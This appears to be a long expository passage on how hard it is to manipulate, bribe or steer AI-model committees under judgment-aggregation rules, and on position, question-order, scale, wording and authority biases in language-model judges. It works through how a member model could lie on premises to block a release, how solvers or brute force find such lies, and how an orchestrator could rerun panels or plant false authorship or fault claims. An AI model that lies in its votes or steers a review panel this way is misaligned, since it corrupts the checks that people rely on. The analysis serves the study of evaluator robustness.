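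Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick argued in *The computational difficulty of manipulating an election* (1989) that the existence of a profitable manipulation does little harm if finding it is intractable. According to Bredereck and Luo's *Complexity of Manipulation and Bribery in Premise-Based Judgment Aggregation with Simple Formulas* (2024), researchers have since usually treated such hardness as a barrier against manipulation, and so as a good property in a rule. The idea is attractive because the impossibility theorems leave so few strategy-proof rules. But it relies on the manipulator's limited ability to compute, and on an AI committee the manipulator may be a program.

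### What "hard" means

Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method always solves it in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size. Doubling the size might then multiply the time by four or eight. With exponential growth, doubling the size roughly squares the time.

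NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" comes with evidence that we can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether we can label each basic statement in a logical formula true or false so that the whole formula comes out true. Checking a proposed labelling is quick, but a formula with 60 basic statements has more than a billion billion possible labellings. A problem is NP-hard if we can translate every problem in NP into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. A fast method for one NP-hard problem would therefore give a fast method for everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

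The class Σ₂ᵖ ("sigma-two-p") lies one level higher. Its questions have the form "is there a choice such that, whatever happens next, the result is the one I want?" The Kemeny rule, which picks the consistent verdict with the fewest disagreements, raises such questions because it can return several tied verdicts. To guarantee that the committee refuses the release (c), Model 2 needs a report for which every tied verdict is a refusal.

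| Model 2 reports | Kemeny verdicts | Certain refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | {a, b, c} | no |
| {a, not-b, not-c} (honest) | three-way tie, one verdict approves | no |
| {not-a, b, not-c} | {not-a, b, not-c} | yes |
| {not-a, not-b, not-c} | {not-a, b, not-c} | yes |

With four reports and four possible verdicts, we can do this by hand. On a large agenda, even testing a single report is difficult, because any one of an enormous number of verdicts might tie for best and approve the release. De Haan explains that checking even one candidate solution to a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem means solving an NP-complete problem.

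### The hardness results

Under premise-based voting, anyone can compute the verdict quickly by counting the votes on the premises and deriving the conclusions. Endriss and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a member can get the committee to agree with that member on more issues by lying. They considered this difference desirable because it makes the rule easy to use but hard to manipulate.

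Their proof constructs a committee of three in which the third member can gain only by solving a satisfiability puzzle. For any formula with m basic statements, the committee votes on each statement and on two further premises, q1 and q2. It also derives m + 2 differently written copies of one conclusion, "q1 is true, or both the formula and q2 are true".

The third member accepts every statement and q1, rejects q2, and therefore accepts the conclusion. The other two members both reject q1 and disagree about everything else, so the third casts the deciding vote on every premise except q1. If it votes honestly, the committee rejects q1 and q2, and therefore all m + 2 copies of the conclusion.

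To win the copies, the third member must get q2 accepted and make the formula true with its reported answers to the m statements. The member then gains m + 2 judgments and loses at most m + 1, so it benefits from lying. If no answers make the formula true, no lie benefits the member. A fast method that found beneficial lies on every committee would therefore also solve every satisfiability problem.

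Baumeister and colleagues extended the analysis to uniform premise-based quota rules, which require the same share of votes for every premise. They showed that, for every such quota, it is NP-complete to decide whether a member can get every judgment it wants from a particular list into the verdict, even on a committee of three. Bredereck and Luo report that this line of work also found most of the forms of bribery and control it considered to be NP-hard. Baumeister and other colleagues later studied the complexity of steering sequential rules through the order in which they process the issues.

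A briber can usually dictate the judgments of only a fixed number of members. On an AI committee, the briber could be anyone who can edit a model's instructions or plant text in the material it reads. Under premise-based voting, bribing any one of the three release models is enough to block the release, because each can make at least one condition fail. When margins are wider and there are many premises, the briber has to choose whom to bribe. Bredereck and Luo relate this choice to a known hard problem in which a lobbyist may rewrite the answers of k voters and wants every proposal to pass. Picking the k most useful voters is hard because each voter's support would help some proposals and be wasted on others.

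For the Kemeny rule, de Haan proved that manipulation, bribery and control by adding or deleting issues are all Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which means that they are among the hardest problems in that class. The conference version, *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Judgment Aggregation* (de Haan, 2017), reports that manipulation is also this hard for groups that lie together, and that it remains so when the members are unidimensionally aligned. With an odd number of aligned members, the Kemeny verdict is just the majority verdict, which is easy to compute, but a liar's false report need not fit the alignment, as we saw when a strict model reported that a change was safe while believing it to be unsafe.

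*Complexity Results and Algorithms for Manipulation and Bribery in Judgment Aggregation*, by Conati, Niskanen and colleagues, proves the same for four more rules. These are the Slater and Dodgson rules mentioned earlier, the MaxHamming rule, which minimises the largest number of disagreements with any one member, and the Young rule, which removes as few members as possible to make the majority verdict consistent. For all five rules, manipulation and bribery remain Σ₂ᵖ-complete even if the manipulator cares about only one judgment, such as whether to release the change.

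### Simple conclusions

All these results concern the worst case. They imply that no method is fast on every committee, assuming the usual beliefs about complexity are right, but they leave open whether the committees people actually set up are among the hard ones. The proof above uses a strange committee, which for ten basic statements needs twelve copies of the same conclusion, built around an arbitrary formula. Endriss and colleagues warn against inferring too much practical protection from theoretical hardness, and de Haan says that further work would have to show that the problems remain hard in restricted settings.

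Bredereck and Luo asked whether computational hardness protects committees that use premise-based voting. They imagine Justine, who heads a committee that funds startups and combines experts' judgments on features such as marketability and profitability. Her conclusions are short. For example, a startup carries short-term risk if it is not marketable or not highly profitable. The existing hardness proofs relied on long or complicated conclusions, so they did not show whether her committee was safe.

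They therefore restricted the conclusions to clauses, which are lists of premises or negated premises joined by "or". A Horn clause has at most one premise without a negation. For example, "not-x, or not-y, or z" is a Horn clause meaning that if x and y hold, so does z.

| What the member wants | A fast method exists for | Still NP-hard for |
|---|---|---|
| To win at least one judgment it cares about, whatever it loses | all clauses | more complicated conclusions |
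| To win at least one judgment it cares about and lose none | Horn clauses, or clauses with no negations | clauses of up to three premises, or a mixture of clauses with no negations and clauses with only negations |
| To agree with the committee on more issues in total | clauses of two premises with no negations | clauses of three premises with no negations, or Horn clauses of two premises |

For the first goal, the member counts the other votes to find the premises on which it is pivotal. Then, for each conclusion it wants, it checks whether changing its answers on those premises would be enough to secure it. In the release example, this leads Model 3 to falsely answer no on whether the change is safe (b). The time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the voting record.

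A release that requires several conditions fits this framework, because refusing it amounts to the clause "not-a, or not-b, or not-d" and so on, which is a Horn clause. The fast methods in the first two rows therefore work for committees that apply such standards, however many conditions there are. A member that only wants to stop one such release needs no method, because it can safely vote no on every condition.

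The remaining hardness comes from conclusions that share premises. Suppose the committee decides on several products at once, each of which requires three conditions from a common list, and a member wants to agree with as many of the results as possible. Rejecting one condition may help with two products and hurt with a third. With an odd committee and majority voting, swapping yes and no throughout turns "x or y or z" into "x and y and z", so the NP-hardness in the last row applies here. Most of Bredereck and Luo's hardness proofs need only three judges, so a small committee does not make the problem easy. The difficulty depends on how many premises and conclusions there are.

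Bribery follows a similar pattern. If the briber can buy only a fixed number of judges, trying every group of judges solves the problem quickly for clauses of two premises with no negations. If the budget grows with the committee, the problem is NP-hard even for these clauses.

In microbribery, the briber instead pays for each changed answer on a premise. This is also NP-hard for clauses of two premises with no negations, even with three judges, if the briber cares about only some issues. It becomes easy if the number of judges is fixed and the briber cares about every issue. Bredereck and Luo also found an apparent mistake in an earlier proof by Baumeister and colleagues about microbribery with a fixed number of judges. That proof had assumed a budget smaller than the committee.

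### Counting the options

Growth rates matter little if the committee is small enough for a program to try every option. Premises are free if every combination of answers to them is possible. Suppose a program can compute a million verdicts per second once it has the votes.

| What the manipulator chooses | Number of options | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| One member's ballot on ten free premises | 1,024 | 0.001 seconds |
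| The order of ten issues | 3,628,800 | 3.6 seconds |
| A panel of five from twelve models | 792 | under 0.001 seconds |
| Which of three premises each of nine judges decides | 19,683 | 0.02 seconds |

The last row includes assignments that leave a premise with no judge. If each premise must have exactly three judges, only 1,680 assignments remain. In each case, collecting the votes takes the most time, but it requires few model calls. An orchestrator can compare all 792 panels with one verdict from each of the twelve models.

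Brute force becomes impractical on larger agendas. At the same speed, trying every ballot would take about a second with 20 free premises, 13 days with 40 and more than 36,000 years with 60. But under premise-based voting, a member can ignore every premise on which it is not pivotal. Suppose nine models vote on 60 premises and each accepts each premise with probability 0.7, independently of the others. A member is pivotal on a premise when the other eight split four to four, which happens 14% of the time. On average it is pivotal on about eight of the 60 premises, and eight premises allow only 256 ballots.

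On a panel of three, the other two members disagree 42% of the time, so each member casts the deciding vote on about 25 premises. A member then has about 34 million ballots to try, which would take about half a minute. Language models share mistakes, so their votes split less often than independent votes would, and the search is usually even smaller.

This shortcut does not work for the Kemeny rule, which weighs all the issues together. A manipulator facing a large agenda under that rule needs a better method than brute force.

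### What a solver can do

Conati and colleagues built such a tool and published it as open source. It uses a maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT) solver, a program that satisfies a set of strict constraints while breaking as few optional ones as possible. This suits the Kemeny rule well, because the strict constraints keep the verdict consistent and each disagreement with a member breaks one optional constraint.

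The program works in rounds:

1. It looks for a false ballot and a consistent verdict that contains the result the manipulator wants, with as few total disagreements as possible.
2. It keeps that ballot fixed and looks for a verdict without the wanted result that has no more disagreements.
3. If there is none, the ballot works. Otherwise the program adds a constraint that rules out the ballot and starts again.

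If Model 2's goal is to block the release, the program succeeds in the first round by proposing that Model 2 copy Model 3's judgments, {not-a, b, not-c}. The committee's best verdict is then the same set, which has two disagreements, both with Model 1. The only verdict that approves the release has four disagreements.

In harder cases, the program's speed depends on how many ballots it rules out after each failure. A simple version rules out only the ballot that failed. The improved version rules out every ballot that would leave the unwanted verdict at least as good as the best verdict containing the wanted result.

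Conati and colleagues tested the program on 405 cases derived from PrefLib, a library of real preference data. They treated the first voter in each case as a manipulator trying to make its favourite candidate come top in every tied verdict. The program had 30 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory for each case.

| Rule | Cases solved (of 405) | Some ballot works | No ballot works |
|---|---|---|---|
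| Young | 241 | 40 | 201 |
| Slater | 169 | 66 | 103 |
| Kemeny | 89 | 61 | 28 |
| Dodgson | 55 | 45 | 10 |
| MaxHamming | 44 | 29 | 15 |

Hardness has an effect under the Kemeny rule, where the program ran out of time or memory on 78% of the cases. The solved cases do not show how often manipulation is possible, because the program can find a ballot that works early but must complete the search to prove that none exists. Some of the ballots that work may also be honest, since the test is only whether the voter can secure the result.

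Across the five rules, the improved version helped mainly by proving that no ballot works, which it did in 357 cases, compared with 22 for the simple version. It found a working ballot in 241 cases, compared with 216. A manipulator does not need proof that no ballot works and can vote honestly if the search fails. Such proofs are more useful to an auditor who wants to show that a particular member could not have manipulated the result.

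These cases involve rankings, where the agenda grows quickly with the number of candidates. Ranking ten candidates requires 45 pairwise comparisons and allows 3,628,800 ballots, compared with 1,024 ballots on ten independent yes-or-no premises. The Kemeny results therefore give a designer little reason to expect computational hardness to protect a committee that reviews software against ten criteria.

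### Votes the manipulator cannot see

The hardness results assume that the manipulator knows everyone else's judgments. An orchestrator usually does, because it collects the ballots. A member would have to learn them, for example by voting last or reading a shared log. If it also had a solver, it could find a useful lie by describing the case to the program. On a small agenda it could do without the solver and work out the result of every ballot, as the test proposed by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues does.

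A member cannot tell where its vote is pivotal without knowing the other members' votes, which a solver cannot supply. Suppose the release committee also quarantines any code it finds unsafe. Model 3 believes that the change is safe but doesn't work. It opposes both the release and the quarantine, but cares more about stopping the release. If Models 1 and 2 agree that the change works but disagree about its safety, Model 3 should vote no on safety and accept the quarantine. If Model 2 instead finds that the change doesn't work, the release fails anyway, and the same lie only causes a quarantine. Model 3 therefore has to know the vote on whether the change works to decide how to vote on its safety.

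A strategic member that can't see the other ballots could still guess them. If it drew 1,000 plausible sets of votes for the other members and tried all 1,024 possible ballots on ten premises against each, it would compute about a million verdicts, which takes a second at the speed assumed above. Its gain would depend on how well it predicts the other members' votes, which is easier if they share its mistakes. Hiding the ballots from members also doesn't stop an orchestrator that holds them from steering the verdict.

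### Hardness for the honest side

Some of the computations that the honest side needs are also hard. Endriss and colleagues proved that computing the Kemeny verdict is complete for Θ₂ᵖ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with a small number of questions to a perfect solver for NP problems. The difficulty arises only when the majority contradicts itself, which is when a committee most needs the rule.

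A manipulator has to predict the verdict its lie would produce, so it also faces the difficulty of computing verdicts. But the committee must decide every case on time, while a manipulator can wait for an easy one. A committee could use an approximate method, and Endriss and colleagues expect that techniques developed for Kemeny elections could perform acceptably in practice. However, two approximate methods can return different verdicts on the same votes, so the choice of method would give the orchestrator another way to influence the outcome. Premise-based voting avoids this problem because its verdict is easy to compute however large the agenda is.

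Checking an agenda in advance can be harder still. An agenda is safe for majority voting if no combination of consistent members can produce a contradictory verdict. Endriss and colleagues show that this holds exactly when every inconsistent set of propositions on the agenda contains an inconsistent subset of at most two propositions. The release agenda fails because {a, b, not-c} is inconsistent but every pair drawn from it is consistent. Deciding whether an agenda is safe is complete for Π₂ᵖ, the class of complements of Σ₂ᵖ problems. Questions in Π₂ᵖ have the form "is it true that for every choice there is some...?"

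This is also manageable at the size of most committees. An agenda of ten issues has 59,048 non-empty sets of propositions that don't include both a proposition and its negation, and a program can go through them all. The designer can therefore check a small agenda for trouble, and the manipulator can search for it, but computational hardness may prevent both on large agendas.

An honest chair can make use of one of the easy problems. When all the conclusions are clauses, Bredereck and Luo's method lets the chair quickly check whether any single judge could have changed a judgment that matters, by mistake or otherwise. In the release example, each of the three models could have done so, and a chair who ran the check would know that the approval depended on each model being right about the condition it had accepted.

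## Position, wording and framing biases in language-model judges

Dietrich's theorems on agenda choice, like the manipulation problems in the previous section, take the members' opinions as fixed. Language models often break this assumption, because an irrelevant change to the prompt can change a model's verdict on the same case. An orchestrator can then change the votes as well as the conclusion the committee draws from them.

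Five kinds of change matter here.

| Effect | What changes | Example with the release committee |
|---|---|---|
| Position bias | The order in which a judge sees the answers it compares | Version X of the change comes before version Y instead of after it |
| Question-order effect | The questions a judge has already answered | A model judges safety after saying that the change works |
| Label and scale effects | The names, numbers or direction of the possible answers | A score of 6 means "very safe" in one prompt and "very dangerous" in another |
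| Wording and negation effects | The phrasing of a logically equivalent question | "Is it safe?" becomes "Is it unsafe?" |
| Authorship and authority cues | What the prompt says about who wrote or endorsed the material | The prompt credits the change to a senior engineer |

The first four do not change the case, so a judge with a settled opinion should not react to them. A cue about the author can be real evidence, since a senior engineer's change may be more likely to work. It biases the judge when it is false or gets too much weight.

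In 2023, Zheng and colleagues named three biases that led language-model judges to favour answers for their position, length or resemblance to the judge's own output. In 2024, Wang and colleagues found evidence that the order of the answers could change the ranking of the models that wrote them. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) recounts that, by 2024, a test of six biases had found signs of bias in about 40% of comparisons.

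### The order of the answers

In *Reliability without Validity*, the largest recent study of position bias, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges built by nine developers. For 17 of the judges, they measured how often the verdict changed when the two answers swapped places. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero, turned off the reuse of stored responses, and repeated each evaluation three to five times.

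The table covers six of these judges on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers, and JudgeBench has 350 harder items on which one answer is objectively correct. A repeatability of 1 means that the judge always gives the same verdict on the same prompt.

| Judge | Repeatability, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swapping, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swapping, JudgeBench |
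|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Mean of 17 judges | 0.944 | 9.9% | 17.3% |

The best judges from early 2026 are much steadier than those in earlier studies, which reported changes in 25% to 50% of verdicts. The preference for longer answers, another bias from 2023, had almost vanished under the study's single rubric. But GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, still changed about one verdict in nine. Norman and colleagues also suppressed the models' built-in reasoning to keep the judges comparable, so the figures may not hold for a judge that reasons at length before deciding.

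Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found a similar pattern on 419 deliberately difficult pairs of answers. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of verdicts for the smallest of their eight judges and between 12% and 15% for the four MiniMax models. The more accurate a judge was, the less the order affected it.

Position still strongly affects some newer models' choices on questions without a right answer. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) asked models which of two attributes a future update should improve. Swapping the options changed the winner in 18.8% of decisive pairs for GPT-5.6-Terra and 46.2% for Claude Sonnet 5. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table because the models were choosing between attributes, not grading answers. But many questions that orchestrators put to committees, such as which of two designs is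 cleaner, are also matters of preference.

### Noise and predictable bias

A judge may change its verdict because it favours a position, or because it is unsure and answers differently each time. An orchestrator can use a preference for the first answer to steer the verdict, but it can't predict a random change.

In the table above, Qwen 3 8B and MiniMax M2.7 changed about the same share of their MT-Bench verdicts when the answers swapped positions, but probably for different reasons. Qwen gave almost identical verdicts when the prompt stayed the same, so the swap must have caused most of its changes. MiniMax was one of the two least repeatable judges, so chance explains more of its changes. Norman and colleagues also measured how far each judge's choices were from an even split between the two positions. The gap was 0.192 for Qwen and 0.020 for MiniMax, on a scale where 0.5 means always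 picking the same position. Without ties, this gap could not exceed half the share of changed verdicts, so ties or differences between runs must have affected Qwen's figure.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple test for distinguishing random inconsistency from position bias. Suppose a judge compares the same two answers in both orders. If it prefers one answer for its content and picks it with probability p each time, whatever the order, it names different winners in the two orders with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. If it instead ignores the content and picks the first answer it sees with probability q, it names different winners whenever it picks the same position twice. This has probability q² + (1 − q)², which is above one half unless q is exactly one half. So if a judge reverses more than half of its verdicts, random inconsistency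 cannot be the whole explanation.

They applied the test to four open-weight models, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each judged answers to 194 prompts in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments. The winner changed with the order in 55.4% of pairs, and the judges picked the first answer 77.8% of the time. Gemma reversed 78.8% of its verdicts, the rate expected of a judge that ignored the content and picked the first answer 88% of the time. Llama (47.3%) and Qwen (42.1%) stayed below one half, so the test cannot show whether they were biased or merely inconsistent. All four models are older than most of those Norman and colleagues tested.

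Judges also differ in which position they favor. On a set of text summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs for which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order. In both orders, Haiku chose whichever answer came second for 794 of these pairs and whichever came first for one. DeepSeek V4 Flash had 142 such pairs. It consistently chose the second position for 68, the first for 38 and neither for 36. An orchestrator that knew a pair was close could therefore usually predict Haiku's choice, but would often be wrong about DeepSeek's.

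Position preferences do not always carry over between tasks. GPT-4o-mini strongly favoured the second summary in *BayesJudge*, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) its majority verdict over repeated runs favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. The second study is small, but the contrast suggests that an orchestrator would need trial runs on the same kind of case to learn which position a judge favours.

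Some apparent order effects are only noise. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gave three closed models multiple-choice questions with the options in different orders, and also repeated questions unchanged. For two of the three models, repeating the question changed the answer about as often as reordering the options did. Studies that swap the answers without repeating the unchanged prompt can therefore overstate position bias.

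Noise can still change a committee's verdict. Suppose each model in the release example randomly reports the opposite of its usual judgment on a condition 10% of the time. Premise-based voting, which normally approves the change, would then approve it only 69% of the time. An orchestrator that wanted a refusal could run the committee three times, with about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one. It would have to discard the other results, which a complete log of the runs would reveal.

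### The order of the questions

A question-order effect occurs when answering one question changes the answer to the next. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, illustrates it with a 1997 Gallup poll. When pollsters asked about Bill Clinton first, 50% of people called him honest and trustworthy, and 60% then said the same of Al Gore. When they asked about Gore first, he got 68% and Clinton got 57%. Gore's rating was 18 points higher than Clinton's when each was asked about first, but only 3 points higher when each was asked about second.

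Kang analyses one mechanism that would produce this pattern, in which a respondent repeats the previous answer with probability r and otherwise answers the new question as if it had come first. Suppose a model, asked each question separately, says 90% of the time that a change works and 50% of the time that it is safe. If r is 0.2 and the orchestrator asks about safety second, the model will call the change safe 58% of the time (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5). The orchestrator can thus raise the chance of a yes to a doubtful question by first asking one that the model will probably answer with yes.

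Evidence on language models is thinner here than for position bias, and the studies mostly report average shifts, not the share of reversed verdicts. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), four open models answered a survey experiment about affordable housing near to and far from the respondent's home. The order of the near and far questions shifted the estimated effect of distance in all four models, by 0.10 to 0.37 on the study's scale. The shift among human respondents was 0.04, which was not statistically different from zero. The study did not directly test the difference between models and people.

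Kang ran a small pilot on a single four-billion-parameter model, keeping each earlier answer in the conversation. The model gave almost certain answers to 17 of 18 pairs of questions, so where question order mattered, changing it could flip an answer rather than make it slightly more or less likely. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) also finds that a model's earlier answers steer its later ones, and that the strength of this effect varies between models, successive releases and system prompts (a model's standing instructions). An orchestrator that updates a judge may therefore change the judge's order effects without noticing.

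The effects have limits. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), a model answered a media survey as many different people. Randomising the question order changed some individual results considerably, but it reduced the average error against the real survey only from 16.8 to 14.8 percentage points, and the model still overestimated and underestimated the same things.

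A question-order effect changes what a member would say about an issue, unlike the path dependence that List studied. Asking each question in a separate call removes the effect, but it also prevents the model from detecting contradictions among its answers.

### Labels and scales

The designer of a judge's scoring scale chooses the numbers, their direction and the words attached to them. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) used data built from four benchmarks and varied the symbols for the scores, the reference answers and the order in which the rubric listed the scores. All three changes made the scores less stable, though some models were much more sensitive than others.

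Reversing the order of the answer options can have a large effect on a small model. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) gave survey questions to a model with about 3.5 billion parameters, listing the options in the original order for half of the samples and in reverse for the rest. On a common scale from 0 to 1, the two averages differed by about 0.20. That would be one point on a scale from 1 to 6, enough to lift a paper with an average of 3.5 above the Agents4Science conference's pass mark. A larger model would probably shift less.

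Such comparisons need a control for variation between repeated judgments, which *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) adds. It reverses which end of the scale is good, converts the scores back, and checks whether they differ from the original scores more than repeated judgments on an unchanged scale differ from each other. If they don't, the judge is inconsistent but shows no sign of being affected by the scale's direction.

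Scales can also distort scores without any reversal. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) reports that model raters tend to give scores near the middle of the scale and avoid the extremes. This makes it harder for excellent work to pass when the pass mark is above the middle, and harder for poor work to fail when it is below. An orchestrator that sets the pass mark after seeing how the judges use the scale can exploit this, even though every judge applies the same rubric.

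Labels matter for yes-or-no questions too. In Kang's pilot, changing which symbols stood for "yes" and "no" altered several results, although the questions were the same.

### Wording and negation

*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that a model that answers two versions of a question differently has not necessarily made a mistake if people could reasonably read them differently. This makes changes in a judge's answers after ordinary rewording hard to interpret as evidence of bias. Negation avoids the problem because a judge that accepts "the team should release this change" must reject "the team should not release this change" to be consistent. The study uses negated statements to audit models' positions on moral dilemmas.

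Framing effects are even easier to isolate when a question has a known numerical answer. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) asked models to compare quantities and varied whether the question contained the word "more", "less" or "equal". The models' answers shifted towards the word in the question, even though the right answer depended only on the arithmetic. *FramingQA* (2026) extends this kind of test to law, medicine, finance and robotics, with questions that keep the facts fixed but presuppose either the correct answer or a wrong one.

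*Framing the Narrative* (2026) measured how loaded terms and one-sided premises affect the stance of models' answers to political questions. The researchers tested ten models on 23 combinations of topic and country. Both kinds of wording pushed every model towards the side they favoured. Models also scored the stance of the answers, so the researchers repeated the analysis with each of three scorers alone. All 60 effects remained positive and statistically significant. The share of answers that changed sides was less certain because it depended more on which model did the scoring.

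The judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* often kept the same verdict when researchers reversed the grading criteria. Models in these studies also change their answers when only the wording or a presupposition changes. Both failures suggest that a vote on whether a change "is safe" may depend as much on that phrase as on the change itself.

### Authorship and authority

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) labelled identical research proposals as either the judge's own work or somebody else's. The label significantly shifted the ratings, but the proposal's actual authorship did not. Feasibility ratings moved in the opposite direction from some other ratings. If this holds in general, an orchestrator can bias a judge with a false authorship label, without giving it any work from the judge's own model family.

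*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a Mistral model. Each model rated its agreement with the same statements when the prompt gave no source and when it attributed them to people of different nationalities. All four agreed less when the prompt attributed the statements to a person from China. DeepSeek Reasoner was built in China, so choosing judges from different countries does not guarantee that their biases differ.

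Claims about the verdict can also sway a judge. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studied agentic judges, which inspect a record of another system's work before they assess it. A note that asserted a fault moved the judges' verdicts far more than a note that asked them to check for one. Asserted beliefs had a substantial effect whatever source the note cited, though the effect was largest for an expert and smallest for an earlier model judge. A note that named a source without asserting anything had about the same effect as irrelevant text of the same length, so the claim caused the shift, not the extra words.

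On four of the five datasets, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success did. A release committee with such judges would be easier to push into blocking a good change than into approving a bad one. The finding is also relevant to committees whose members see one another's verdicts, because an earlier judge's mistaken verdict acts as a false claim about the answer.

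Language-model judges can be influenced by cues that their written explanations don't mention. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges favoured answers labelled as coming from experts, followed by those from unspecified humans, language models and unknown sources, in that order, but almost never mentioned the label in their reasons. An auditor who reads only the explanations would miss most of the effect.

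### What voting does to a bias

Majority voting amplifies a bias that the judges share. Suppose nine judges compare two equally good answers, and each independently picks the first with probability 0.6. The majority then picks the first answer with probability 0.73, and with 101 judges it does so about 98% of the time. This happens for the same reason as in Condorcet's theorem, except that each judge leans toward an irrelevant feature instead of the truth.

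The same arithmetic applies to question order. In the example above, asking about safety after asking whether the change works raised each model's chance of answering "safe" from 50% to 58%. If nine such models voted independently, the chance that the committee finds the change safe would rise from 50% to 69%.

Opposite position biases can cancel out in a majority vote. If one judge on a panel of three picks the first answer with probability 0.6, another with probability 0.4 and the third with probability 0.5, the majority picks it exactly half of the time. The biases cancel only partly when more judges lean one way than the other. With two judges at 0.6 and one at 0.4, the majority picks the first answer 55% of the time, compared with 65% if all three were at 0.6. In both cases, the cancellation does not make the panel any better at telling the answers apart.

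Correlated errors among judges limit how much voting can amplify a bias, as well as how much it can improve accuracy. If nine judges who each pick the first answer 60% of the time always voted alike, the panel would also pick it 60% of the time. Real panels fall between independence and identical voting, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.56 among the accurate frontier judges it tested. Averaging the judges' scores instead of counting votes leaves a shared bias at its original size.

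Whether a real panel's biases add up or cancel depends on its members. *BayesJudge* found that all three of its judges leaned towards the second answer, while *WARP* (2026) found that all five of its judges, each from a different developer, favoured the first. A panel made up of either set of judges could amplify their shared bias. Judges can also have opposing biases. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) tested three judges on 500 items each and found that DeepSeek and Qwen slightly preferred the second position, while Nemotron strongly preferred the first. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), most judges favoured whichever mathematical proof came first, but GPT-4o and one specialised judge favoured the second.

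Studies have found conflicting effects of combining judges on bias. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) formed groups of two to five judges that rated the sentiment and toxicity of texts. Average bias fell as the groups grew, with the largest improvement from one judge to two. Groups whose judges also differed in prompt or scale did better than groups whose judges differed only in model. These results would be expected if many of the judges' biases differed, but they do not show that grouping would remove a bias that all the judges shared.

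Taking repeated votes from one model helps little. When Yang and colleagues did this with the smallest Qwen3 judge, its accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Repeated sampling can average out some of a judge's randomness, but not its systematic biases.

Debate can make a judge more biased. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a judge give an initial verdict and then debate it with a critic that was instructed to encourage disagreement. They tested 480 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and 439 from another dataset. On MT-Bench, swapping the order of the two answers changed 22.8% of the judge's verdicts before the debate, 40.6% after one round with DeepSeek-V3 as the critic, and 38.3% after three rounds. The verdicts also became more sensitive to longer answers and to claims about what most people prefer. The measure counts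 random changes too, so part of the increase may come from less stable verdicts rather than a stronger preference for one position.

Ma and colleagues also tested a meta-judge, a model that reads several judges' verdicts before giving its own. When it selected the best verdict, its biases were about the same as a single judge's. When it wrote a new judgment based on the verdicts, its biases were smaller. How a committee combines its members' opinions therefore affects its framing biases as well as the logical consistency of its verdicts.

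### When one answer is clearly better

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that position bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality. This is good support for the claim that framing matters only in close cases. A defender of AI committees could argue from that claim that the orchestrator can decide little beyond which of two nearly equal answers wins.

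*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that shuffling the answer options on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test changed between 0.5% and 6.2% of frontier models' answers, with no significant loss of accuracy. Small models changed 25% to 30% of their answers, but about as often from wrong to right as from right to wrong, which suggests noise rather than a preference for a position.

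Majority voting suppresses a shared position bias when most judges pick the better answer in either order, and amplifies it when the order decides which answer most judges prefer. Suppose each of nine independent judges picks the better of two answers 95% of the time when it comes first and 85% of the time when it comes second. The majority picks it more than 99% of the time in either order, so a gap of ten percentage points shrinks to less than one. For a close pair, suppose each judge picks an answer 60% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The majority then picks it 73% or 27% of the time, so a gap of 20 points grows to 47.

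However, judges can find a case close even when one answer is objectively correct. Each item in JudgeBench has such an answer, while the labels in MT-Bench record people's preferences. The judges in the study by Norman and colleagues changed more verdicts on average on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, although the two strongest judges changed fewer. The effect of framing depends on whether the judge can tell the answers apart, so a committee of weaker models may be open to framing on questions that an expert would find easy.

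Position bias is not always strongest in close cases. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) gave judges two identical plain answers in both orders, and they declared a tie every time. The order affected their verdicts only when one answer included what looked like citations. A test with identical answers can therefore miss position bias that a judge shows on real material, where the answers differ in style as well as substance.

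Committees also tend to matter most in close cases, since a single judge is usually enough when the answer is obvious. The release example is a close case. If a different wording leads Model 3 to call the change unsafe, the committee refuses it, even though the code is the same and no member has lied.

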